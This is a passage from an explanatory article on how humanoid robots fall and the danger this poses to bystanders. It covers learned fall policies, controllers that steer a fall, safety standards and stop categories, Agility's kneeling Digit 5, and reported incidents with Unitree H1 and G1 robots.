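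Wang and colleagues also trained a falling policy for the padded robot, which learned to land on its thickly padded knees. Unlike the other rewards, this policy's reward gives points when designated parts, such as the forearms, touch the ground. Padding seems to have changed which contacts are discouraged, but the reward still penalises joint acceleration, jerky commands and collisions between the robot's own limbs. An episode also ends if the head hits the ground. The cameras and lidar remain exposed, so they still need protection.

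Cheap humanoids take a different approach, with parts that owners can make themselves. *Arcadian* (Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot about a metre tall that costs around $6,800 to build and has 3D-printed parts strengthened with embedded metal. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) presents a humanoid with 3D-printed gearboxes for under $5,000, and its builders ran extensive tests to address doubts about plastic components. Printing makes a broken leg cheap to replace, but a fall that destroys a motor is still expensive. Motors and computers make up 90% of the $6,000 parts cost of the robot in *ToddlerBot*.

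Published reward weights show no clear sign that builders of tough or cheap robots relax the damage penalties in training. The G1's torque weight is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the walking reward that Sabatini and colleagues list, 10⁻⁶ in the reward that Xu and colleagues use and 2.9 × 10⁻³ in the one from Shi and colleagues. The largest is almost 20,000 times the smallest, although all three are for the same model of robot. This doesn't mean that one project values the motors 20,000 times as much as another, because a weight has meaning only relative to the other terms in its reward. With so much variation for one robot, comparing weights between a cheap robot and an expensive one would reveal little.

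A better test would use the same robot with and without padding. Engineers could lower the damage penalties step by step until parts began to break, then compare how many tasks the robot completed at the lowest safe setting for each version. If padding allowed much lighter penalties and the robot completed more tasks, that would be good evidence that tougher hardware reduces the need for trained caution.

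## Falling near people

The fall that damages a robot least may be the worst for someone beside it. In a sideways fall, the protective policy from Meng and colleagues makes the Unitree G1 land on its torso to protect its hands. If someone were kneeling on that side, the heaviest part of a 35 kg robot would land on them. Falling the other way might spare the person but break one of the robot's hands.

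*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events involving people and humanoids into twelve kinds of accident. The most common is "fall onto human", with 18 events, followed by blows from an arm or torso, with 15. These counts suggest that falls deserve attention as a danger to people as well as to hardware, although they do not show how often a falling robot injures someone.

### Steering a fall

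*Direction-changing fall control of humanoid robots* (Goswami, Yun and colleagues, 2013) describes a fall controller with two separate goals, limiting damage to the robot and limiting damage to others. If the space around the robot is empty, the controller tries to limit damage to the robot. If the robot could hit a person or an object, the controller prioritises avoiding the collision and tries to change the direction of the fall. *Safe Fall* (Yun, Goswami and Sakagami, 2009) had already demonstrated this change of direction with a simulated robot resembling Honda's Asimo.

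A full-sized humanoid that gets a mild push while standing takes about 800–900 milliseconds to hit the ground, and many falls are faster. Recognising the fall uses up part of that time, so the robot has very little left to act.

Once the robot passes the point where its balance controller can recover, the fall controller maps everything within 1.5 times the robot's height and finds the gaps. It then considers three kinds of action: doing nothing, lifting a leg, or stepping to one of many possible positions. For each one, it models the robot as an inverted pendulum to predict the direction of the fall, and gives that direction a score:

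s = ½ · s₁ + ½ · s₂

s₁ measures how unsafe the direction is compared with the others, and s₂ measures how far it lies from the middle of a gap. The controller picks the action with the lowest score.

Lifting a leg or stepping changes the direction of a fall because a toppling robot rotates about an edge or corner of its support area, the area under and between its feet. A robot pushed from behind normally tips over the front edge of both feet. If it lifts its right foot, only the left foot supports it, so it tips around that foot's front right corner and falls to the right.

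The robot can also swing its arms and trunk to change how its mass is distributed, which Goswami and colleagues call inertia shaping. The resulting rotation nudges the fall towards a gap, and the robot can start these movements while its legs are still stepping.

In one simulation, a 54 kg, 1.3 m humanoid was pushed towards an object 1.2 m in front of it. Without the fall controller, its head would have hit the object. Taking a step turned the fall about 100° away from the object, and adding inertia shaping turned it 180°, so the robot landed almost on its back. That would be ideal for a person standing in front, but anything fragile on the robot's back would take the impact.

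### Three dolls and a gap

Goswami and colleagues also tested the controller on a real NAO, a humanoid 57 cm tall that weighs 5.2 kg. They divided the half-circle in front of it into four 45° sectors and ran four trials, each with dolls in three sectors and a different sector left empty. A machine gave the robot the same push from behind each time, and the robot fell into the empty sector in all four trials.

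Goswami and colleagues give no error figures for the doll trials. In a separate test, in which the robot lifted its right leg, the controller predicted a fall 114° from straight ahead, but the robot fell at about 90°. A robot aiming for the middle of a 45° sector has 22.5° to spare on either side, so an error of 24° would take it into the next sector. They think the main cause of the error was that the robot began to tip over the corner of its foot and then rolled onto the edge. The hardware also limited the controller to running about 30 times a second, compared with 1,000 in simulation, and the motors sometimes stalled under load.

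They expect a larger robot to do better, because it falls more slowly and has more time to step. But a mistake would also be more serious, because the 54 kg robot would release about 24 times as much energy in a fall as the NAO if the two have similar proportions.

The dolls were easier to avoid than people would be, because the controller received their positions in advance and assumed they would not move. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, taken from a safety standard. At that speed, a person covers about 1.3–1.4 m during a robot fall lasting 800–900 milliseconds, so someone could walk into an empty gap after the robot has chosen to land there. The scores also depend only on position and size, so a person counts the same as a box of the same width.

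### What learned policies can detect

Recent learned policies are much better at protecting the robot, but they are still not trained to protect others. The fall policies from Meng and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, Ju and colleagues, and Azulay and colleagues have no reward term for people. The first three also use only body sensors, which measure things like joint angles and tilt, so they cannot detect a bystander before touching one.

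Shi and colleagues note that a falling humanoid can damage objects around it, and they hope to add perception of the surroundings in future work. In their measurements, the policy reduced the total kinetic energy of the robot's moving parts, but a larger share of it was in the shoulders and elbows. The robot also spreads its legs. Someone close by might therefore face a slower torso but limbs that sweep a wider area.

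The policy from Meng and colleagues also braces with the arms, and it sometimes turns the waist 180°, which a person cannot do. A bystander who expects the robot to fall like a human could misjudge where its arms will go.

The experiments don't show whether protective falls are more dangerous to people than uncontrolled ones, because the robots fell onto floors, stairs and other terrain, and none of the four teams measured the force of a fall on a human dummy. A policy that lands gently may also hurt a person less, since the force on the robot's shell equals the force on whatever it hits.

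Adding a camera would not be enough to make these policies safe. A reward that penalises hard impacts favours landing on a person over landing on concrete, because a person is softer. A policy without a camera cannot aim for a person, but one that could recognise soft surfaces might learn to land on people if it had no penalty for hitting them.

The policy from Azulay and colleagues uses a depth camera to help find nearby support and obstacles before impact, but it was trained only on terrain, with no people. It may therefore treat a person as an obstacle, as support or as neither, and the published tests do not show which.

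Other recent work could help, though it was designed for other purposes. The controller from Ju and colleagues can accept a stop request from an operator or a system that monitors the workspace. When they manually triggered the policy for abandoning a flip, a real humanoid landed on its feet in 17 of 19 trials. A monitor that detected someone approaching could make the same request. *Test-Time Motion Steering for Perceptive Humanoid Fall Recovery* (Azulay, Hsieh and Yu, 2026) describes a method that lets a task objective influence how a fallen robot gets up, for example by rolling left or right. This method might also keep the robot from rolling into someone.

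Getting up can also put people at risk. *ROOF* (2026) trains a G1 to stand up from under an obstruction by moving out from under it or pushing it aside. The policy uses only body sensors. If someone bent over the robot to help, those sensors might register much the same contact as from a loose plate, which the policy has learned to push away.

### Grabbing the nearest support

Staying upright is usually better for both the robot and the people around it. A robot that is losing its balance can reach for support or take a recovery step, but near people it would have to avoid stepping where someone is standing.

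Anne, Dalin and colleagues (2022), in *First do not fall*, taught TALOS, a 1.75 m, 100 kg humanoid, to lean on a wall when one of its legs fails. In their method, D-Reflex, a neural network uses the robot's posture and the distance and angle of the wall to estimate the chance of staying up for each of 441 points on the wall. The robot then puts its hand on the point with the highest estimate. Choosing the point takes about 17 milliseconds on the robot's own computer. The training data came from 882,000 simulated attempts.

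A hand on the wall could realistically have prevented only 37.6% of the simulated falls. The table shows how many of those falls the robot prevented.

| Where the robot puts its hand | Avoidable falls prevented |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (no reflex) | 26.4% |
| A random point | 19.8% |
| The best single point on average | 47.3% |
| The point D-Reflex chooses | 76.4% |

The first figure is above zero because some faults, such as a locked ankle, do not always make the robot fall. Reaching for a random point was worse than doing nothing, because the arm movement upset the robot's balance. On the real TALOS, the researchers cut the power to a knee and covered the wall with a mattress. D-Reflex prevented the fall in three of four situations.

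D-Reflex assumes a flat wall at a known distance, and Anne and colleagues plan to extend it to furniture. Newer methods such as *RecoverFormer* (2026) also learn to use contact to recover. Robots are getting better at finding support, and sometimes the nearest support will be a person.

A rough calculation shows what that person would have to hold up. If the robot's centre of mass is a horizontal distance d outside its foot and its hand pushes at height h, staying up requires a sideways force of

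F = m · g · d / h

For a 100 kg robot with d = 0.2 m and h = 1.2 m, the force is about 160 newtons, roughly the weight of 16 kg. The first impact would add to it. Few people could brace against that without warning. If the person stepped back, the robot would lose its support and fall towards them.

An engineer could prevent a robot from leaning on people to keep its balance by removing every point on or near a person from the list of possible supports before the robot chooses one. The robot would then have fewer ways to recover and would fall more often in crowded places. The engineer would also need to make the robot steer its fall, since it could still land on someone.

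### Three ways to count people

Suppose a falling robot can choose between three directions, with the made-up figures below. A weighted penalty is the expected repair bill plus a weight W times the chance of injuring a bystander.

| Fall | Chance of injury | Repair | Total, W = $40,000 | Total, W = $100,000 | Total, W = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 4% | $500 | $2,100 | $4,500 | $40,500 |
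| Sideways | 1% | $2,000 | $2,400 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Backwards | 0.2% | $6,000 | $6,080 | $6,200 | $8,000 |

The robot falls forwards with the lowest weight, sideways with the middle weight and backwards with the highest. Falling forwards saves $1,500 in repairs compared with falling sideways, but is four times as likely to hurt the bystander.

The choice also depends on the robot's price. Suppose W stays at $100,000 but every repair costs four times as much. Falling forwards now totals $6,000 and falling sideways $9,000, so the robot falls forwards. An expensive robot would put the bystander at greater risk than a cheap one, even if the designers of both put the same value on an injury.

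This trade would be harder to notice in a real reward, where the weights are rarely in dollars. If an engineer added a penalty for hitting a person to Meng and colleagues' reward, with the same weight as hand contact, the policy would treat a blow to a person as no worse than an equal blow to the robot's own hand.

Under a strict priority, the robot compares the chance of injury first and considers repair costs only to break a tie. In the example, it falls backwards, whatever the repairs cost. But estimates almost never tie exactly, so the robot would accept $5,500 of extra damage to reduce the chance of injury from 0.21% to 0.20%, a difference far too small for it to estimate reliably. Treating nearly equal chances as ties would fix this.

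A hard constraint sets a maximum chance of injury, and the robot picks the cheapest fall that meets it. With a limit of 1%, it falls sideways. It then has no reason to reduce the risk further, even if doing so would cost very little. In a crowd, every direction may exceed the limit, so the constraint alone would not determine how the robot should fall.

A sensible rule would combine the last two. The robot would choose the fall with the lowest repair cost within a strict limit on the risk to people. If no fall met that limit, it would choose the one least likely to injure anyone, regardless of the damage to itself.

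Some evidence suggests that a ranking can work better than weights, though it concerns the robot's own head. In simulations by Ju and colleagues, a robot using a single flip policy with the best of eight damage weights still hit its head in 24.0% of trials, compared with 27.7% for the ordinary flip policy. Their ranked system of separate policies cut this to 1.6%, while completing 59.6% of flips instead of 61.9%. With a less sensitive switch, it completed about 62% of flips and the robot hit its head in 4.6% of trials. Some of the benefit may come from the separate policies rather than the ranking. A version for bystanders would also need a different order, because this one puts the flip first whenever that looks safe.

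A constraint is also only as reliable as the predictions behind it. The controller that Anne and colleagues used treats the hand's contact with the wall as a hard constraint, but the hand rarely landed exactly on the chosen point because the controller still modelled the robot as undamaged. A limit on fall direction would need a safety margin for the same reason. With a margin of 24° on each side, the size of the NAO's error, a 45° gap between two people would contain no acceptable direction.

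Keeping people at a distance means engineers don't have to predict which way a robot will fall. But the robot may be walking towards someone when it starts to fall, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that its stopping time depends on its balancing policy and where it is in its stride. The distance therefore has to allow for the slowest measured stop.

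## What safety standards require of robots that must keep balancing

Factories decide how far to keep people from a moving machine by calculating how far someone could walk before it stops. Safety standards set the rules for this, and most are published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Following them is usually voluntary, but DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's accident insurers, explains that the EU presumes a robot meets its machinery law if the maker has applied the relevant European standards.

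Nearly all of these standards assume a machine that stays where it is when the power goes off. A standing humanoid does not.

### Injury counts, breakage does not

ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, so damage to a machine does not count as harm unless it hurts someone.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, separates safety from performance when it discusses balance. Safety means avoiding harm to people nearby, and it is a minimum that a robot either meets or fails. Risk to the robot itself falls under performance. A humanoid that smashes both hands in a fall but hits no one has therefore performed badly without failing on safety. Robot-learning papers often use the word "safe" differently. In the name of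 SafeFall, a protective falling system for the Unitree G1, it refers to the robot.

The standards use the term "safety function" only for something that detects a hazard to people and then acts to prevent or limit the harm. A safety function must also be reliable. The most important ones on industrial robots must usually meet performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. DGUV also expects an architecture in which no single fault disables the function.

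Features that protect equipment do not count as safety measures under these rules, even if they also protect people. For example, a manufacturer might design an industrial arm to stop when its motor current jumps, to save the gearbox in a collision. The same feature would probably stop the arm when it hit a worker. But DGUV lets testers count a limit on force or speed only if it is a designated safety function. Otherwise, they have to switch it off while measuring how hard the arm hits, or assume the greatest force and speed the arm can reach.

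A feature designed to protect a robot's hardware may not protect people. A threshold that suits a gearbox may be far too high for a rib, and nobody has shown that the feature still works after a sensor fails, because the manufacturer expected nothing worse than a repair bill. Both objections apply to a protective fall, so an assessor should give SafeFall no credit for protecting bystanders without separate evidence.

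A balance controller is a harder case, because staying upright protects both the robot and the people around it. Prather and Keller treat balancing as part of the safety system, so someone has to prove that it is reliable. Operating experience alone will not be enough to prove this for a long time. Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even with no dangerous failures, that record would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 22,000 hours, and performance level d requires a rate about 46 times lower.

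Engineers normally avoid this problem by calculating the figure from the known failure rates of components. Prather and Keller point out that this doesn't work well for balance, because a robot can fall when nothing in it has broken, for example if a push is too strong or the floor is too slippery. They suggest measuring how often the robot succeeds at a given behaviour in given conditions, and borrowing methods from self-driving cars, where engineers face the same problem.

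### Stopping a robot that cannot just switch off

Machines have two main kinds of safety stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by hitting a red button. The safety system normally triggers a protective stop, for example when a scanner detects someone too close, and the machine can resume its program afterwards. IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, sorts stops into three categories by whether and when they cut the power.

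| Category | Power | Fixed arm | Standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cut at once | brakes hold the joints | probably falls |
| 1 | stays on until the machine has stopped, then cut | stops smoothly, then brakes hold | falls at the end unless it has reached a resting pose |
| 2 | stays on | holds still under power | keeps balancing, but falls if the power later fails |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. For an arm bolted to the floor, power off is the obvious safe state, where the machine can't hurt anyone.

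Brakes would not solve the problem for a humanoid. They would turn it into a statue standing on two small feet. Prather and Keller give 66 kg as the average weight of current humanoids. If the centre of mass of such a robot were 0.9 m up and 0.1 m behind the front edge of its feet, a steady push at that height would tip it over once it exceeded

F = m · g · d / h = 66 × 9.81 × 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 72 newtons

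That is about the weight of 7 kg. A robot whose joints lock in mid-stride may fall without being pushed. Prather and Keller conclude that engineers must assume any locked pose is unstable.

*Built for the Real World* describes how Agility Robotics added an external safety controller to its robot Digit, which until then had only a remote emergency stop. If communication with the controller failed, the robot fell. This was a new hazard, and most safety standards forbid a stop from creating one. Agility later moved the safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop.

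A controlled stop also carries risks, because a walking humanoid may need to take another step or swing its arms to come to rest, and either movement could hit someone. Prather and Keller want standards for particular workplaces to specify which of these movements are acceptable. They also sketch a scale for how a robot responds to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

| Level | Response |
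|---|---|
| 0 | cuts power to everything at once |
| 1 | uses brakes to absorb the robot's energy |
| 2 | curls up to endanger a smaller area, wherever people are |
| 3 | checks its surroundings, then moves to a safe state |
| 3-1 | does the same with reserve power if the main supply fails |
| 4 | always moves so that a collapse would miss people |

This is a starting point for discussion, not an adopted standard. The trained falling policies that ignore bystanders would reach level 2 at best. Level 4 is attractive because it doesn't depend on anything working after the failure, but it would rule out a lot of useful work. For example, a robot leaning forward to hand someone a box would collapse onto them if it failed.

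### Which robots the standards cover

In 2025 the MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, circulated a proposal for a new standard, arguing that existing standards did not cover balancing robots in factories. The gaps listed in the table come from that proposal and from Prather and Keller.

| Standard | Covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | industrial robots and their installation | risks from moving around |
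| ISO/TS 15066 (2016) | people sharing a space with industrial robots | assumes a fixed or stable base |
| ISO 3691-4 | driverless industrial trucks | excludes robots that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | personal care robots | excludes industrial work, and refers to wheelchair standards for stability |
| R15.08-1 (US) | industrial mobile robots | considers tipping only because of a heavy or distant load |

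ISO published a revised ISO 10218 in 2025. According to Inmotion's *Cobot Safety*, a guide to robots that work alongside people, the standard's second part now includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate document. The revision did not add the missing requirements for robots that can fall over.

The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. By June 2026 it was a committee draft under review by ISO's technical committee, and it still needed a wider enquiry and final approval before publication. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes quadrupeds as well as humanoids. A second part will cover installing these robots for particular jobs.

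The draft standard applies only in workplaces that keep out the public or restrict their access, so it doesn't cover humanoids in shops or homes. It also excludes robots whose operator has sole control of their speed and direction. This could leave out a humanoid steered by joystick, even though it balances using the same kind of trained policy as a covered robot and would hit the ground just as hard.

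For robots outside industry, ISO points to ISO 13482. A revision of that standard was further along in June 2026, as a final draft awaiting formal approval. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, widens the scope from personal care to both personal and commercial service robots, and bases requirements on the conditions of physical contact with people. It does not cover industrial or medical uses. The same humanoid could therefore come under one standard in a warehouse and another in a shop, and meeting the first would not show that it met the second.

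Robot makers are helping to write the industrial standard. According to Tech Briefs (2025), the leaders of the American delegation come from Boston Dynamics, Agility and a trade association for automation. These companies know the most about how their robots fail, but they would also bear the cost of strict limits, so it matters that users and regulators take part too.

Prather and Keller think dedicated standards will also need agreed tests, since no published test method was designed for humanoids. They suggest tests such as pushing a standing robot, making it carry a load over uneven ground, and knocking it down to measure the impact and its final pose. Passing these tests would not guarantee safety in a real workplace, because no set of tests can cover every combination of task, floor and disturbance. So they also want a measure of stability that the robot can monitor as it works, so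 it can change its plan before it loses balance.

### Contact limits for a falling robot

ISO/TS 15066 limits how hard a robot may press or strike 29 places on the body, based roughly on where pain begins. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* explains that the specification distinguishes clamping, in which the robot traps part of the body and keeps squeezing, from a brief bump, in which people can tolerate more force.

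The most quoted limit on contact force is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg. The gripper maker Robotiq cites it as a recommended maximum for contact in general. Inmotion warns against applying it to all contact, because 140 newtons is the limit for clamping at the chest, and the limit for a bump there is about twice as high.

In simulation, SafeFall's protective falls still had an average peak contact force of 1,279 newtons, about nine times the chest limit for clamping and between four and five times the limit for a bump. The comparison is rough because the simulated robot hit the ground, not a person. A chest gives way, which makes the impact longer and the peak lower. DGUV also calls for test measurements to be filtered to remove most of any signal above 100 hertz, which would shrink a spike lasting a few thousandths of a second. Contact area also matters, since a sharp edge can exceed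 the pressure limit at a modest force.

However, a person on the floor may be worse off than the figure suggests. Someone lying under a robot cannot move away, so the lower limit for clamping applies, which is 140 newtons for the chest. A 35 kg G1 weighs 343 newtons, so it would reach that limit by resting 41% of its weight on someone's chest, even if it came down with no impact. A 129 kg robot would reach it with 11% of its weight.

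Energy gives another comparison that does not depend on how hard the floor is. DGUV represents the chest in its tests as a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. At 280 newtons, twice the clamping limit, the spring has absorbed

E = F² / 2k = 280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules

If the G1's centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 172 joules. A person's chest would reach its limit after absorbing less than 1% of that energy. Better falling policies can direct the energy elsewhere, but they are unlikely to bring a fall onto a person within these limits.

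Strictly, the limits do not apply to such a fall, because they were developed for robot arms in planned collaboration and generally exclude accidental contact with bystanders. Prather and Keller say the right limits for humanoids are completely unknown, because nobody has worked out how the robots' force and energy would spread over a person's body.

Some of DGUV's other requirements for robot arms would also be hard for a falling humanoid to meet. The robot must not knock the operator over, and designers should generally rule out contact with the head. Anyone the robot traps must have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. Releasing the brakes lets a trapped person push an arm aside, but if a humanoid is lying across someone, it only loosens the limbs, and the robot's weight stays on the person.

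The limits are under revision. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* records that work on a successor to ISO/TS 15066, covering biomechanical thresholds and data, began in June 2025. A separate ISO draft, *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts*, would cover moving machinery in general. The draft allows 0.18 joules per square centimetre for the mildest class of impact. The G1's 172 joules would have to spread evenly over about 950 cm², or one and a half sheets of A4 paper, to stay within that limit.

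### The humanoid that kneels

A robot's fall onto a person is hard to make harmless, so the better approach is to make sure the robot cannot fall on anyone. Agility's earlier Digits worked behind barriers for this reason. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, a 1.81 m, 129 kg humanoid designed to work near people without barriers. *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми* (Фокин, 2026) reports that Digit 5 signals its movements with lights and sounds, steers around people, and stops or sits down if they come dangerously close.

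In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes this as cowering. The robot is responding to a person rather than to a threat to itself, although kneeling does look like self-protection and may well spare the hardware, since a robot near the floor has less far to fall. A robot trying to protect its hardware from a forklift would do better to step out of the way than to kneel.

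The stop categories explain why kneeling makes sense. A robot that stops on its feet still needs power to balance, and if the power fails, the 129 kg machine can fall on someone nearby. Kneeling reduces that danger and, if the pose is stable without the motors, can make it safe to cut the power. If kneeling lowers the centre of mass by 0.4 m, any later fall also releases about 500 joules less energy.

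MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes an independent safety controller on the robot that can intervene without a cloud connection. Digit's kneeling when it detects a person therefore appears to come from this controller rather than from a reward that penalises falls or collisions. This separation is useful because retraining the robot to work faster should not teach it to stop kneeling. However, the system still relies on AI to detect people, so the robot would not kneel for someone it missed. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for this system, says it and Agility will check the safety-related software and AI against IEC and ISO standards before an outside body certifies them.

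Timing may be the hardest part. Prather and Keller give the example of a safety zone whose radius is the robot's height, roughly how far it can fall. Suppose someone walking at 1.6 m/s comes round a corner 3 m from Digit 5, which is 1.81 m tall. They will enter the zone after about three quarters of a second. If the robot took two seconds to detect them and kneel, it would have to see them from 5 m away. Near blind corners, it might need to walk more slowly, keep its distance or kneel before anyone appears.

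Agility is aiming for what it calls cooperative safety, in which people and robots share a space but do not handle the same object at the same time. Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, said at a 2025 conference that no humanoid had achieved it, Tech Briefs reported. In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described it as a development goal for Digit 5. The first customers should get access in the first half of 2027.

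There seems to be no public figure for how much work time the robot loses by kneeling, but Agility's other targets allow a rough estimate. Digit 5 is meant to run for 90 minutes and recharge in nine, which would allow 21.8 hours of operation a day. The company says more than 20 of those hours could be productive, which leaves up to 1.8 hours for other interruptions. If each kneel took 30 seconds, including getting up again, the robot could kneel about 218 times a day, or once every six minutes, before productive time fell below 20 hours. If someone passed every minute, it would lose half its working time.

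Barriers avoid those interruptions but take up space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that a warehouse could not surround each of 150 robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those figures are in feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 m²). So kneeling is probably worth the lost time in large, quiet areas, but a robot beside a busy walkway may get more done behind a wall.

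## Incidents with balancing robots

Since early 2025, several videos have shown humanoid robots, mostly Unitree's H1 and G1, kicking, hitting or nearly hitting people. Balance control probably caused one of the best-known incidents and may have contributed to two others. In most of the rest, a person was too close while the robot performed a movement that someone had programmed or demonstrated.

### The H1 on the crane

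In July 2025 Cix Liv, who runs the San Francisco robot-fighting company REK, posted a video of a humanoid nicknamed DeREK hanging from a crane. The robot suddenly thrashed its arms and legs, knocked over equipment and brought the crane down. Ngo (2025) reports in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* that the crash narrowly missed nearby technicians.

Liv blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." His account is better evidence of the cause than most such incidents have, because he was there and was admitting a mistake. However, he published no logs, and his appeal for repair money gave him a reason to want attention. Futurism raised the possibility that the incident was a publicity stunt, and Ngo notes that nobody had independently verified the video. Liv said the robot could still walk afterwards.

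Press reports disagree about basic facts. Most identify the robot as an H1, but Futurism thought it was a G1. Fox News places the incident in a Chinese factory and says the crane only nearly collapsed. *Inside San Francisco's Robot Fight Club* (Vance, 2025) says REK was working from a San Francisco warehouse, so Fox may have confused this clip with one from China two months earlier. eWeek's *Robot Fight Club Powered By VR Will 'Be The Next UFC'* says DeREK lost its stability sensors, which would be a different fault. That may be a loose paraphrase of Vance, whom Futurism (2025) quotes as saying the robot could not "depend on its usual stability mechanisms".

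The crane was probably there to protect the robot. According to Dynamic Business, engineers suspend humanoids during tests so that they don't fall if they malfunction. If Liv is right, this precaution put the robot in a situation that its policy could not handle.

### How a balance policy can thrash in mid-air

Nobody has published DeREK's policy or sensor data, so the following explanation is a reconstruction. It assumes that the policy outputs target joint angles, as the Booster T1's does.

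**Balance corrections have no effect in the air.** *Locomotion Beyond Feet* (2026) points out that most methods for humanoid locomotion use only the legs. When a standing robot tips forward, it can press its toes into the floor, and the floor's push turns the body back. When the robot hangs from a crane, the same command only moves the foot, and the body keeps whatever tilt the strap gives it.

**The error persists and the commands grow.** A network without memory would answer a constant tilt with a constant command, so a persistent error is not enough by itself. But the T1's policy also receives its own last command as an input, which allows it to build on what it has already tried. Suppose it follows the rule

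aₜ = 0.9 · aₜ₋₁ + 0.5 · e

where a is the correction to a joint angle and e is the tilt. If the strap holds the robot at a tilt of 4°, the correction starts at 2°, reaches 13° after ten steps, or a fifth of a second, and levels off at 20°. On the ground, the tilt would normally shrink as the correction took effect, and the commands would shrink with it.

**Unloaded legs move fast.** The motor drivers produce torque in proportion to the gap between a joint's target and actual angles, so a leg needs a gap to hold the body up. With a stiffness of 200 Nm per radian, for example, 50 Nm of support requires a target 14° beyond the joint's actual position. When the leg hangs free, the same command throws it towards the target.

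The H1 weighs 47 kg and can produce up to 360 Nm at a joint, according to New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?*. Even 100 Nm at the hip would accelerate the foot of a straight 8 kg leg, 0.8 m long, to about 8 m/s over a 57° swing.

When the legs swing one way, the torso turns the other way and the robot sways on its strap. The sensors register this as a new loss of balance, and the policy responds with more leg movement. If each swing caused another 30% larger, the tenth would be almost 14 times the size of the original disturbance. If each caused one 20% smaller, the motion would die out. A small difference in the policy or the strap could therefore determine whether a robot settles or thrashes. The motors' torque limits eventually stop the growth, but by then the robot may be moving violently enough to topple a crane.

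Training would not correct this behaviour if the simulated robot never hung from anything. A check for falls might not catch it either. The simulated training environment described in LocoMuJoCo's *Unitree H1* detects falls by checking the robot's orientation, the height of its centre of mass and the orientation of its back joint. A robot hanging upright at normal standing height could pass all three checks. The T1's policy also gets no input from foot sensors, so a policy like it could not directly detect that the floor was missing.

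If this reconstruction is right, the thrashing came from self-protective control. The policy had been trained to stay upright, so it kept correcting for a fall that the crane was already preventing, which caused more damage. A policy with no representation of a harness or of being held could produce the same movements, so they would not mean that the robot was trying to escape, although Futurism described it as seeming to try to break free of its harness.

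Alternatively, some of the flailing might have been attempted punches and kicks. REK was also training AI models on videos of fighting moves, and a "full body policy" could be one that copies such moves while keeping its balance.

Engineers could test the reconstruction by hanging a simulated H1 from a strap and running the same policy. They could also compare policies trained with and without ending the episode at a fall, to find out whether the value of staying upright mattered. Blocking the balance policy until the feet carry weight would be a practical safeguard and should not affect ordinary walking.

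### Two earlier clips of the H1

In May 2025 a video showed another H1 flailing close to two people. New Atlas reports a theory from the YouTube channel Chris Wabs that the robot was about to perform at a public event and that a tether from its head to a stand had disturbed its balance. The controller might then have reacted as if the robot were falling. New Atlas also suggests that the handlers may have run a program that did not work as expected. Unitree had not given New Atlas an explanation.

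The tether theory resembles Liv's account, but the mechanism may differ. If the robot's feet were on the floor, its corrections would have had an effect, and the tether would have pulled against them. A policy trained to recover from brief pushes might respond badly to a steady pull at the head.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries of press coverage. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* attributes the incident to the robot's "auto-correction system" and says that the robot knocked over the computer controlling it and stopped only when someone cut the power completely. This fits the balance theory but adds little independent support, because the summary may be repeating the same online speculation. Even the setting is uncertain, since Ngo places the incident in a factory and New Atlas' source places it at a public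 event.

If the robot was hanging, cutting the power was the right response, because the strap would hold it up.

An earlier video, from February 2025, appears to show an H1 lunging at a visitor to a festival in Tianjin. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* says the visitor had held out a hand to shake, attributes the behaviour to "a programming or sensor error" and mentions no injury. New Atlas says security staff restrained the robot, but New Atlas could not verify that the clip was authentic.

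If a programming error made the robot perform the wrong gesture, balance control need not have been involved. If a sensor error indicated a forward tilt, the balance policy might have made the robot step forward to prevent a fall that was not happening. The robot could also have stumbled. A quick step in the direction of the fall would help it stay upright but would look like a lunge to a bystander. The public evidence does not favour any of these explanations.

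Calling such an incident an "attack" implies an intention that nobody has shown. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) cites Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Agility Robotics, who warns that a humanoid's dance move invites more misleading assumptions than the same move by a robot arm. The same is presumably true when a humanoid stumbles.

### Kicks that someone had asked for

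In December 2025 a G1 kicked an engineer in the groin while copying a person's movements. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* lists more than a dozen articles about the kick, several of which say the engineer crouched or knelt in pain. One article attributes the kick to a delay between the person's movement and the robot's, and another to an error in measuring distance.

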